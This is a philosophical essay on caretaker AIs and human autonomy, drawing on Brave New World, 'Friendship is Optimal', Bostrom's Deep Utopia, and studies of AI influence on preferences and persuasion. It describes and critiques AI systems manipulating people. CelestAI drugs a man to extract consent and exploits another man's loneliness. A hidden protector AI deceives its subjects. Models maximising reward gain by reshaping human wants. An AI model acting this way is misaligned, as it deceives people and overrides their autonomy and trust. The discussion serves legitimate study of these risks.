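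Hick believed that God goes on perfecting people after death, so that even the lives of those who drown need not end in waste. The AI cannot offer them an afterlife. Critics such as Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, doubt that the growth of souls can account for all the suffering there is, even with an afterlife. Hardship also ruins some people's characters instead of improving them. Hick's God hides so that people can freely come closer to him, whereas the AI hides so that they never come closer to it. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) sets out Hick's argument in steps, and the argument depends on the claim that a relationship of love and trust between people and God is an ultimate good, for which the evils are necessary.

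It is also not clear that even God needs to hide. *An epistemically distant God?* argues that the freedom Hick cared about was the freedom to enter a personal relationship with God, and that people could have this freedom without God being hidden. Similarly, someone can know that her father exists and still refuse to speak to him.

The same goes for the villagers. Suppose an AI announced that it would prevent nuclear war and other disasters on that scale but do nothing about floods. The villagers would know that nobody was going to hold back the water, so they would build the dyke, and the danger would be real. This AI would give them everything that the defence from Hick requires without deceiving anyone. It might need to keep some details secret, since governments that knew exactly when it would stop a war might take more risks up to that point. But it could publish its rules and keep quiet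 about particular cases, as a decent police force does.

When the dyke broke, parents would beg a god that didn't hide to save their children, and it would have to refuse them openly. A hidden god never has to answer them. This seems more likely to show that its reason for refusing isn't good enough than to count in favour of hiding, though some people would disagree because grieving parents may reject even a good reason. If an AI could save a child and the only harm would be to other people's sense of independence, and it couldn't bring itself to tell the parents so, it should probably save the child. Concealment spares the god from having to justify itself, which is a poor reason to trust it more than the dictator.

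### What John would get

The protector god would at once give John the poetry he demanded from Mond. If Frankfurt is right, John would also get the goodness and sin he demanded, at least whenever the AI had left his choices alone. He demanded God too, and the AI shows itself only as an absence, like the God Mond described. But if John prayed for his mother's recovery and she got better, he might be thanking God for something the AI did.

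He would also get some danger and a good deal of unhappiness. People in the god's world grow old, fall ill and lose the people they love, and nobody gives them soma for it. In this respect, it is much closer to what he wanted than the World State or the dictator's sectors. He would probably live there contentedly, or with the kind of discontent he preferred, and never suspect that a god ruled it.

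John would be less pleased if he found out. The god's subjects only feel that they govern themselves, and John had already turned down Mond's substitute for danger because it offered the feeling without the real thing. He also knew that Mond was experimenting on him and could run away to a lighthouse, whereas the god's subjects don't know about their experiment and can't leave it. John claimed the right to catch typhoid, along with everything else on Mond's list, and under the protector god he might well catch it, because the AI would let him fall ill if it calculated that one more recovery would look suspicious.

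## Wants shaped by the caretaker

Tegmark's dictator and protector god mostly accept people's wants as they are and arrange the world to suit them. CelestAI, the AI in "Friendship is Optimal", also changes the people themselves. It has to ask their permission first, and almost everyone gives it.

### How CelestAI gets permission

In the story, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoon and hires a studio run by Hanna, an expert on AI. An AI she built for an earlier game had shown signs of wanting to take over the world, so the studio shut it down. She gives the new AI, CelestAI, which appears to players as a pony princess, the single goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She also adds limits, which are described in the *Friendship is Optimal* entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling. CelestAI may not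 coerce anyone into uploading. It also may not alter someone's brain to make them enjoy a new life, unless they want the change at a fundamental level and agree to it aloud or in writing.

CelestAI follows the letter of these limits but not their spirit. It accepts consent from people who are uninformed or even drunk. Lars supports the uploading business because he expects to make money from it, but he thinks ponies are for girls. At an uploading centre, he drinks a single virtual beer and gets drunk, apparently because CelestAI has put a large dose of alcohol into his blood. It then talks him into agreeing to upload.

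Other people need less pushing. Many of the first to go are terminally ill. A girl called Rachel runs away from an abusive mother. David is lonely and has no luck dating, and CelestAI uses this to persuade him, telling him that women at college chase "alpha bad boys", though nothing in the story confirms it. In the virtual world he lives with Butterscotch, a game character CelestAI gives a full mind after he arrives. The departures also make the real world worse, because many of the people who leave did necessary but unrewarding jobs, so CelestAI never has to threaten the people who stay. Lars, for example, finds that his money is worth less and less.

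Uploading destroys the body and changes the mind in ways common to everyone, such as teaching it to move on four legs and to find ponies attractive. CelestAI makes further changes only on request. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times, then learns that CelestAI could have made him enjoy it, but that he would have refused the offer at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to come to want the change, and CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did. It alters his brain at his request, and he devotes himself to drinking and sex.

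CelestAI does not kill people who refuse to be uploaded. They live on in a collapsing civilisation, and it fails to persuade the last man on Earth before he dies. It then turns the planet into computers to run the virtual world, and later does the same to other stars and galaxies. It takes in one alien species that happens to fit its programmed definition of "human" and uses the others as raw material. The uploaded people are healthy, do not age and will probably never find out about this.

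In *MLP*, a long review of the television series, Gwern recalls that the story split readers rather evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw "a particularly horrifying dystopia". A typical reader thought that it "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, some fans needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a blog post by a science-fiction writer, takes a middle view, arguing that humanity got absurdly lucky, since most people survive in some form and get what they value, but that the consent rules should have been a good deal tighter. The post also objects that CelestAI creates new minds to satisfy other people's values without checking whether those values are sane or ethical.

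Some of this disagreement comes from readers focusing on different parts of the story. Grinding up inhabited planets is monstrous whatever one thinks of uploading, and Hanna might have prevented it with a better definition of "human". If we leave the aliens out, it is harder to say whether Lars, who is now very happy, has grounds for complaint.

In the blog post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman went through the AI systems of the day and wrote, "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" Neither AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, nor GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, had the kind of utility function the story assumes, a built-in measure of how good every outcome is. This is a fair point about how engineers build these systems, but engineers do train them to score well on some measure, and an AI can learn to change people's wants without anybody writing a goal like CelestAI's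 into it.

### Consent and the sleeping child

The World State shapes people's wants before they are able to object, using sirens on babies and loudspeakers on sleeping children. CelestAI is a real improvement on this, because it works mostly on adults who already want things and needs their spoken consent before it uploads them. People can keep refusing, as the last man on Earth did.

But CelestAI also controls much of what leads a person to say yes. A patient's consent to surgery on a broken leg means something partly because the surgeon did not break the leg. CelestAI let Lars have a month he would hate because he would then ask for help. Its rule stops it from altering the mind of someone who says no, but it can look for circumstances in which that person will say yes, and it understands brains well enough to find them. Huxley's technicians are clumsy in comparison and have to play a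 Beta child the same lesson some 47,000 times.

### Sour grapes

Wants can also shrink without anyone planning it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called wants formed this way adaptive preferences. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without noticing that this is why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience, as when someone lives in both town and country and finds she prefers the country. Someone who has learned from experience usually keeps her new preference when her options change back, whereas the fox might well want the grapes again if he could reach them.

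In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. A planner who went by their satisfaction before then would have had no reason to bring them water.

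Nussbaum also saw that adapting is often healthy, so she does not condemn every want that has adjusted to circumstances. Small children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the idea, and are probably better off. She lists things that everybody should be able to do or be, including being healthy, getting an education and having some control over their surroundings, and she distrusts contentment where people lack them. An Epsilon's contentment is suspect on almost every count. CelestAI's residents have excellent health and all the play and company they could want, so Nussbaum would worry about them much less. But they have no control over the AI that runs their world, so she would still worry, mainly for the reasons that Pettit worries about kind masters.

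The Controllers decide what people may have and then deliberately shape their wants to fit. Nobody did this to Elster's fox or Nussbaum's villagers. This makes the Controllers wrongdoers, but it doesn't by itself show that the Epsilon's wants are any less his own than the villagers' wants were.

### Two tests of whether a want is your own

Harry Frankfurt, who devised the example of Black and Jones, suggested in 1971 looking at what people think of their own desires. One addict might crave a drug and wish he didn't, while another has the same craving and is glad of it. If the first gives in, he has in a sense acted against his own will. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly held that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their wants and either accept or change them. On this kind of test, a want is yours if you would stand by it now, on reflection. You don't need to know where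 it came from, and few people do. Pearce's hope for drugs that help people live up to their own ideals relies on much the same idea.

Lars passes this test easily, because he enjoys being a pony and is glad that he does. He arguably passed even before the change, when he disliked being a pony but wanted to like it. But the Betas pass too. They are glad to be Betas and, if asked, would presumably be glad that they feel this way. The State gave them this attitude in their sleep, so their approval is evidence only that the sleep-teaching worked.

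The Epsilons fail the test of present endorsement because they seem to have no attitude to their own desires. The Epsilon liftman in *Brave New World* is overjoyed whenever the lift reaches the roof, and it is hard to imagine him wondering whether he ought to care less about roofs. Frankfurt called a creature like this a "wanton". The test therefore counts against the State only in the case of people it has damaged too badly to endorse anything. Dworkin saw the danger, and his early work sensibly required that manipulation or deception should not have shaped the reflection itself. Applying that requirement means asking how people came to approve of their wants as well as whether they do.

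John Christman argued in a 1991 paper that whether a want is your own depends on how you came to have it. Roughly, it is yours if you did not resist the process that gave it to you, or would not have resisted had you paid attention to it, so long as nothing was preventing you from thinking about it properly. The best-known example of a want that fails because of its history is in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). A dean wishes that Beth, a philosopher, were more like her colleague Ann, who works very long hours because she has come to value philosophy above everything else. He hires brainwashers, who install Ann's values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and, when she reflects on her new values, thoroughly approves of them. Ann and Beth now value the same things and feel the same way about valuing them, but most people would say that only Ann's values are her own. Mele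 argues that this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control what she values.

The Betas and the Epsilons both fail a test of this kind. An adult Beta might say that she would not have resisted the loudspeaker, but she would say so because of the loudspeaker. Christman's last condition is meant to rule out approval produced in this way.

The results differ among CelestAI's residents. If a woman who is dying of cancer hears an honest account of uploading and agrees to it with a clear head, her history gives little to object to. Rachel is a child, but she has excellent reasons of her own to run away. David might not have resisted even if he had seen what CelestAI was doing, since he badly wanted the company it offered. Lars's upload fails the test because he was drunk. His later change is less clear. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange to have their own values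 altered, and Lars asked for it, possibly after he had seen through the trick. But CelestAI had used a beer to get him to upload, and by then he had no body to go back to, so he could choose only between being an unhappy pony and being a happy one.

### If everyone is conditioned

Mond would object that Ann's values came from somewhere too, perhaps from a father who praised her only when she worked. He told John that people believe whatever they have been conditioned to believe. If a want must be free of outside causes to count as our own, none of us has wants of our own, and if some causes are acceptable, somebody has to say which ones.

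One reasonable answer is to judge an upbringing by what it lets people do afterwards. Parents who teach a girl to read usually hope that she will like certain books, but she can go on to read others and decide that her parents were wrong. The World State conditions Deltas to hate books, which removes one of the things that might have undone their conditioning. Everyone there knows that sleep-teaching exists, but most people never have the solitude, books or acquaintance with other ways of living that they would need to act on that knowledge.

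It also matters why whoever shapes a person's wants picks one want over another. The Hatchery produces people who love lifts because London needs liftmen. A farmer who raises his son to love farming may be doing something a little like this, and we tend to think worse of him the more he was thinking about the farm. CelestAI picks wants for Lars in order to satisfy him, not to get work out of him. That sounds kinder, but it leads to a different problem, because some wants are much easier to satisfy than others.

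### Changing a want instead of meeting it

People who design AI systems usually treat human preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when preferences change and the AI is one of the things that changes them. An obvious goal for such an AI would be to maximise this total:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

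The AI acts over $H$ steps. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$, the AI takes action $a_t$, and the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The person's state of mind at that step, including their wants, beliefs and moods, is $\theta_t$, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score that a person in that state of mind gives to what has just happened. The AI adds up these scores, which measure how satisfied people are at each step by the standards they hold at that step. The AI's actions also affect $\theta_t$, so it can raise the total either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, even though using people's own standards seems respectful.

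Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, exposing him at every step gives a total of 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. An AI that maximises the total will therefore always convert Bob if it looks at least three steps ahead.

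A gentler case shows how the same thing could happen with a caretaker. Suppose Ruth wants to write a good novel. With the AI's help, she needs five rather frustrating years, which she scores at 2 a year, and she scores her life at 10 a year after that. Alternatively, the AI can coax her out of the ambition and leave her with a passion for crosswords. She would score the year of coaxing at −5 and each year after it at 9. Over twenty years, helping her write the novel gives a total of 160 points and changing her gives 166. The AI should change her, even though a novelist's year scores higher than a crossword-solver's, because changing her saves four years of frustration.

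The novel's extra point a year adds up, so helping her with it catches up after twenty-six years and wins over longer periods. Telling the AI to be patient doesn't reliably solve the problem, though, because a more skilful AI could make her love crosswords at 10 a year, and then the novel would never catch up. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases in which the AI can make one permanent change to a person. If the changed person's long-run average score would be higher than the best the AI could achieve without the change, an AI that looks far enough ahead will make the change. Looking only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait brings clicks immediately and does its damage later, which is one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons.

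A consent rule like CelestAI's would slow the AI down without stopping it. The AI could let Ruth's drafts go so badly for the first two years that she rates both years 0 and begs it to remove her ambition. Removing it would take a third year, also rated 0. Seventeen years of crosswords rated 10 each would then bring the total to 170 points, still more than the novel would give her.

The obvious fix, scoring everything by the wants Ruth had at the start, would protect her from being steered toward crosswords, but it might also hold her to an ambition she would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues borrow a worse case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

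Scoring everything by people's final wants is worse still, because the AI can then ignore every earlier objection. Suppose Alice asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. An AI that aims at her eventual satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to improve her diet. She ends up contentedly eating burgers and approves of everything the AI did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Frankfurt's test has the same weakness, since it relies only on Alice's judgment at the end.

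"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI that can influence what people want, and finds that each one either rewards unwelcome influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious objectives forbids the AI to make people's wants develop differently from how they would have without it. That would rule out good teaching. It would also be hard to apply to a caretaker that had brought people up, because nobody could say what those people would have wanted if it had done nothing.

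Carroll and colleagues also notice that the numbers in Bob's case fit a different story in which the influence looks good. A boy who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing could have exactly the same scores as Bob. Mond is partly right, because comparing someone's wants before and after a change does not show whether anybody has wronged him. We also have to know what the wants are for and what the change did to his ability to reconsider.

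Many researchers define a safe AI as one that does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue more broadly, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, that a powerful AI can also influence those intentions, so it could do exactly what people intend while gradually narrowing what they are likely to intend. In their simulations, people's goals and values shifted drastically even when the AI's influence on them was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These are toy environments, so the figures are weak evidence about real people, but they suggest that a small, steady push in one direction can have a disproportionate effect. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on how far an AI may influence values, and want designers to protect people's long-term agency as a separate goal. They also think that AI systems will increasingly have to judge when agency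 is at risk, because people won't be able to. A caretaker AI would then have to judge whether its own influence was putting people's agency at risk.

### What chatbots already do

No AI manages anyone's life the way CelestAI does, but many people ask chatbots what to do. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI models to rate the conversations and checked a sample against human ratings. The main model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95 per cent of the time.

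They looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted belief, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude confirmed people's fears that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software, a common use of Claude.

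Users' ratings are more relevant to Frankfurt's test. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average, though, where there were signs that people had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But where people had come to believe something false, the share was still above average.

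Approval was a poor guide to whether a conversation had done people any good, and it was least reliable when they could not see what had gone wrong. A company that trained its chatbot to collect thumbs-up ratings would have some of the incentives of the AI that converted Bob. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over. The model neither encouraged such answers much nor discouraged them, which is less alarming than the raw ratings but offers little protection.

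The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anybody's deeper wants changed over the following months. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. The study shows that some people hand over their judgement and like doing so, but not that a chatbot gave them new values.

Persuasion experiments can measure changes of mind directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, the AIs raised agreement by about 13 points, and elite competitive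 debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by about 8. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by about 4 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited its messages to about 50 words. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

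Making many factual claims helped the AIs persuade people. They made about 37 in a conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. This is partly reassuring, because giving someone reasons is very different from playing slogans to her in her sleep, and Christman and Mele could both accept a want that came from hearing good arguments. But inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, so using their own judgement didn't protect them.

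The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. In this group the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. A single 15-minute conversation therefore does very little to people's opinions months later, and an opinion about government policy is very different from a desire to be a pony. But the World State's planners thought repetition was worthwhile, and a caretaker AI could talk to people every day from childhood. Nobody has run an experiment on that.

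### When a caretaker may change what people want

A ban on all influence would be absurd, since it would stop an AI from teaching anybody anything. One of Carroll and colleagues' proposals is more promising. It lets the AI influence a person only if every version of that person who might result would judge the AI's plan at least as good as doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI must leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues admit that it will often have to leave people alone, because one dissenting version is enough to block a plan.

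Under a looser rule, the AI would ask only the person as she is now and the person she would become, and would make sure that the present one understood the question. Suppose that CelestAI had changed Lars for a week, changed him back, and then asked whether he wanted the change to be permanent. He would have known what he was choosing and would have answered with his old wants. If both versions of him said yes, it is hard to see who would have a grievance. If Ruth the novelist and Ruth the crossword-solver each thought the other was wasting her life, the AI would leave her as she was. Some people would be less satisfied than the AI could have made them, but that seems acceptable if it keeps the AI from choosing who they are.

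For the rule to work, the AI would also have to be forbidden to cause the misery that makes people ask. Permanent changes call for much more caution, because people can't try them first. Someone who uploaded for a week, for example, would have no body to return to. The rule also doesn't help with babies, who have no earlier wants to consult. Somebody has to shape them, and the best available standard is whether they grow up able to examine what they were taught and reject it, which the reading lessons allow and the sirens prevent.

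By these standards the implanted-desire objection succeeds completely against the World State. Against CelestAI, it succeeds in Lars's case but not in that of a dying woman who understood what she was agreeing to. Against caretaker AIs in general, it depends on what they count as success. If an AI counts satisfying wants that it chose because they were easy to satisfy, the objection holds however happy people are, since the method would be expected to make them happy. If it doesn't count these, and offers changes only on the terms that Lars should have had, most of the objection goes away. Someone would still have to check which kind of AI it was, and people whose wants it had already adjusted would be less reliable judges.

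## Danger, effort and purpose in a solved world

In *Brave New World*, John complains to Mond that "nothing costs enough here". He had already made the same complaint to Henry Foster, a scientist at the London Hatchery, who protested that the new Conditioning Centre had cost twelve and a half million dollars.

John objects that life in the World State requires no pain, effort or risk, but his examples involve different hardships. The young men in his pueblo story hoe among biting flies, which is unpleasant but unlikely to kill them. In the lines he then quotes from *Hamlet*, a prince risks death for something worthless, "even for an eggshell".

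Mond answers only the demand for danger, with the Violent Passion Surrogate, a monthly dose of adrenalin. He doesn't try to supply effort. He says that a civilised man has no need to bear anything seriously unpleasant, and that it would upset the whole social order if men started doing things on their own.

A caretaker AI that could do everything better than people might unintentionally make their efforts pointless, even if it never discouraged them from doing things.

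### Losing the job and losing the point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well. He assumes "technological maturity", meaning that people have nearly as much control over nature as anyone could ever achieve. They can also redesign themselves, easily changing their moods, talents and tastes. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that he deliberately skips the problems of getting there in the book so that he can ask, "What then?"

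In his 2005 reply to Kass, Bostrom had already denied that redesigning people must lead to Huxley's world, calling the World State's crippling of minds "the exact antithesis" of what transhumanists propose. Bostrom (2005) adds in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the novel has become an emblem of technology used for "social conformism and shallow contentment". In the interview, he mentions it only as one of the dystopias that most people can name, though they would struggle to name one utopia. His reply to Kass distinguishes his utopia from the World State because his would not stunt people. It doesn't answer John's complaint that life in the World State requires too little sacrifice, because very capable people could also find that they had nothing to do.

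According to Hammerton's (2024) review, the book *Deep Utopia* distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. In "deep redundancy", people also lose the practical reasons for what they do in their own time.

Nadia, a hypothetical running coach, also runs every morning. An AI that can analyse every stride puts her out of business, but her society is rich and she has plenty to live on. In this state of shallow redundancy, she has lost her profession and perhaps some of her standing, but she still has to run to keep her heart healthy. Then somebody invents tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep, which is one of Bostrom's own examples. Nadia's heart is now healthy whether she runs or not. She might say that she runs to clear her head, but a small adjustment to her brain would clear it faster. She can get every benefit of running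 more easily by staying in bed. If she still runs, it must be because she thinks running is worth doing in itself.

People would not need to study Italian if an AI could write it directly into their brains. Bostrom compares practical needs like paying the rent and brushing one's teeth to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He wonders whether people without these needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

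Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the easier problem. Schools could prepare children for a life of hobbies, conversation, art and sport. According to the Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review*, he also points out that nobody thinks of children or pensioners as unemployed. This seems right as far as it goes, but pensioners who take up gardening still have to do the work to grow their vegetables.

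### Pleasure, beauty and golf

The Independent reports Bostrom's five answers to deep redundancy as "five rings of defence". Bostrom starts with pleasure and adds the others to it.

He thinks people are too quick to sneer at pleasure. In the interview he says it "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that many critics would change their minds if they could sample what a mature technology would offer. As an example, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Book Review* that people could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling what Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity, mixed with what they felt when their first child was born.

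A drug much nicer than soma would still be the same kind of thing, because someone who took it would feel wonderful regardless of what she had done that day. Soma's bad effects, including Linda's death, are good reasons to want a better drug, but John would have the same complaint about the better one.

Bostrom's next answer is what he calls the texture of experience. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, which is roughly how some religions have imagined heaven. The feelies have texture too, since they show the audience something as well as pleasing them, but they offer nothing to understand. A woman who sees why there is no largest prime number has learned something true, and in this respect her pleasure differs in kind from anything the World State gives its public. Mond himself has such pleasures when he reads Shakespeare.

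But she can have beauty and truth without effort or sacrifice. Alexander imagines an AI giving people the taste of a great critic overnight. So this answers the objection that these goods would be lost much better than it answers John's complaint that nothing requires enough sacrifice.

The third answer is activity that people do for its own sake. Alexander pictures an English gentleman who drinks tea, walks his dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He achieves little, but nobody would say he had drugged himself. The World State has plenty of this kind of activity. Children play Centrifugal Bumble-puppy, catching a ball flung from a steel tower by a spinning disc, and adults play Obstacle Golf. The Controllers want to keep the factories busy, so they approve a new game only if it needs at least as much apparatus as the most complicated existing one. But the players aren't thinking about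 the factories. Their golf is the same kind of activity as golf in a solved world, and they may enjoy it just as much.

The main difference is that people in Bostrom's world are free to do other things, such as spend ten years alone learning one piano sonata. A citizen of the World State who wanted to do that would find the solitude unbearable because of his conditioning, and his friends would report him.

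Enjoyment is also a poor guide for people who can redesign themselves. Bostrom takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character named Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving furniture legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but his life seems boring. People who could adjust themselves like this could easily get rid of boredom, so they couldn't tell whether their lives were good from the fact that they weren't bored.

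Bostrom's fourth answer, "artificial purpose", starts with the example of golf. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, and they could put it there by hand. They adopt the goal, and the rule that they must use a club, because they want something to attempt. In a solved world, people would similarly have to include "without asking the AI" in their goals. People already accept this kind of limit when they walk up Snowdon, which has had a railway to the top since 1896.

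Artificial purpose is no advance on Obstacle Golf, which already has an arbitrary goal and awkward rules. But it differs in kind from the Violent Passion Surrogate, which gives Mond's patients the chemistry of fear when nothing is at stake. A golfer whose hands shake over the last putt is afraid of missing it, which could really happen.

### The girl's garden

The fifth answer is ties to other people and to traditions, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement. In the simplest case, Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to do something herself, so a machine can't do it for her. Bostrom admits that this is "a bit hokey". Alexander finds some versions gimmicky, such as one in which a man promises to be miserable unless his friend climbs Everest.

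More natural cases are easy to find. Spencer Greenberg, who conducted the interview, mentions a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked their friend because they wanted to hear from him. Similarly, a woman may be the only person left who can carry out her grandmother's last request, and someone who observes Yom Kippur can't have a robot fast for them.

John's story about the garden is a case of this kind. If the girl had only wanted to get rid of the weeds, anyone could have hoed them, and in London a machine would have done it. The hoeing showed her which young man could stand the flies, so he could hardly send someone else. Mond replies as if the hoeing were only a way to get a girl. John's own example of something that "costs enough" would therefore survive in a solved world, so long as people still set one another such tests, though not in the World State,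 where Lenina would think him mad.

The World State has rituals too, but a Solidarity Service doesn't depend on any particular person, and a dancer who falls ill can be replaced. Mond says that the State takes "the greatest care" to stop people from loving anyone too much, and without such love nobody minds who attends. Of Bostrom's five answers, this one differs most from what Mond provides.

Bostrom thinks that people would also notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which we can't see by day. While there are wars and diseases, people overlook them, and are right to attend to urgent needs first. Alexander doubts that religion, at least, would last. If superintelligent people worked out which faith was true, going to church might become like filing a tax return, and if none was true,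 they would have no reason to go.

The more serious weakness is that these purposes depend on people continuing to want one another. Greenberg says that a friend of his still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that some of her other friends have switched to the AI. Bostrom expects that artificial companions may become very compelling. He won't say whether this would be bad, since disapproval might only show how old we are. But if a person's friends all come to prefer the AI's company, that person loses the kind of purpose that is supposed to survive deep redundancy.

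The problem is worst in parenting. Bostrom imagines an AI nanny that is better for a child than any parent, with even its flaws chosen for her benefit. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes his point that "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do some harm. Nadia harms only herself if she refuses the robots that would keep her fit, but a father who refuses the nanny harms his daughter to preserve his own sense of purpose.

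A father may still have a purpose even when a robot nanny gives better care, because a daughter who loves him wants him at her school play, not the robot. But she wants him there because he brought her up. If the nanny had done it from birth, she would want the nanny. Families could keep this purpose only by declining some excellent help before the child was old enough to say what she wanted. A caretaker AI that met every request as well as possible might end these ties without anyone deciding to give them up.

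### What makes something an achievement

Purposes of these kinds give people something to do, but John would also want to know whether they had achieved anything by doing it. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process through which a person competently causes a result. Difficulty is a matter of effort, so it varies from person to person, and tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man recovering from a stroke. To cause a result competently, a person must understand well enough how her actions bring it about. Someone who typed at random for a year and happened to produce a proof would have worked hard but would not have achieved the proof.

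Bradford thinks that achievements are valuable largely because they exercise our will and our reason. The result may be worth nothing, like the eggshell that John's prince risks death for. On her account, people can also achieve something without being the best at it, even if others could have done it more easily. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but people still consider winning the title an achievement.

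The presence of a superior AI does not make anyone's achievements worthless. Redesigning human nature threatens them more, because it removes the effort. If Nadia can have her legs and lungs improved whenever a hill feels steep, no hill will stay difficult. She could look for steeper hills, but she could also have herself improved again when she found them.

She could agree not to, as players do in games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game by its goal, its rules and the player's attitude. The goal can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and the player accepts them because they make the activity possible. For Suits, playing a game meant voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. These can still be as hard to overcome as anything else in life.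 Marathon runners, for example, could cover the distance by car, but running it still makes their legs hurt.

The grasshopper of Suits's title, borrowed from Aesop's fable, argues that when machines supply everything, games will be the only thing left to do, so a life of playing them is the ideal. Bradford and Suits together give a good answer to the part of John's complaint that concerns effort. People in a solved world could still do very difficult things if they followed rules against making them easy.

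Alexander isn't sure that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, the Olympics would become a contest in sticking to the training plan, and the favourite might lose the gold medal because she missed a session for her mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Officials would have to decide which advantages were unfair, and he thinks most sporting "talent" would come from arguing over the definitions.

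These problems affect spectators and officials more than the lifter. A perfect forecast that she will lift 150 kilograms depends on her training hard, and she still has to lift the bar. Sports already have weight classes and rules against motors, and a solved world would need many more such rules. But Alexander has noticed a real loss. People often attempt things because they don't know whether they can do them, and a computer that was never wrong would tell them beforehand. They could refuse to look at the forecast, but they would then have another rule to follow.

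### A climber who cannot fall

Suppose Nadia takes up climbing. She climbs a rock face knowing that an AI is watching and will catch her if she slips. She reaches the top without slipping.

By Bradford's standard, the climber has achieved something. The climb took all her strength, and she knew what she was doing with her hands and feet. The AI did nothing, so none of the credit belongs to it. By Suits's definition, she was playing a game, since the AI would have lifted her to the top if all she wanted was to be there. Most climbers today use ropes that will hold them if they fall, and other climbers don't tell them that their climbs were pointless.

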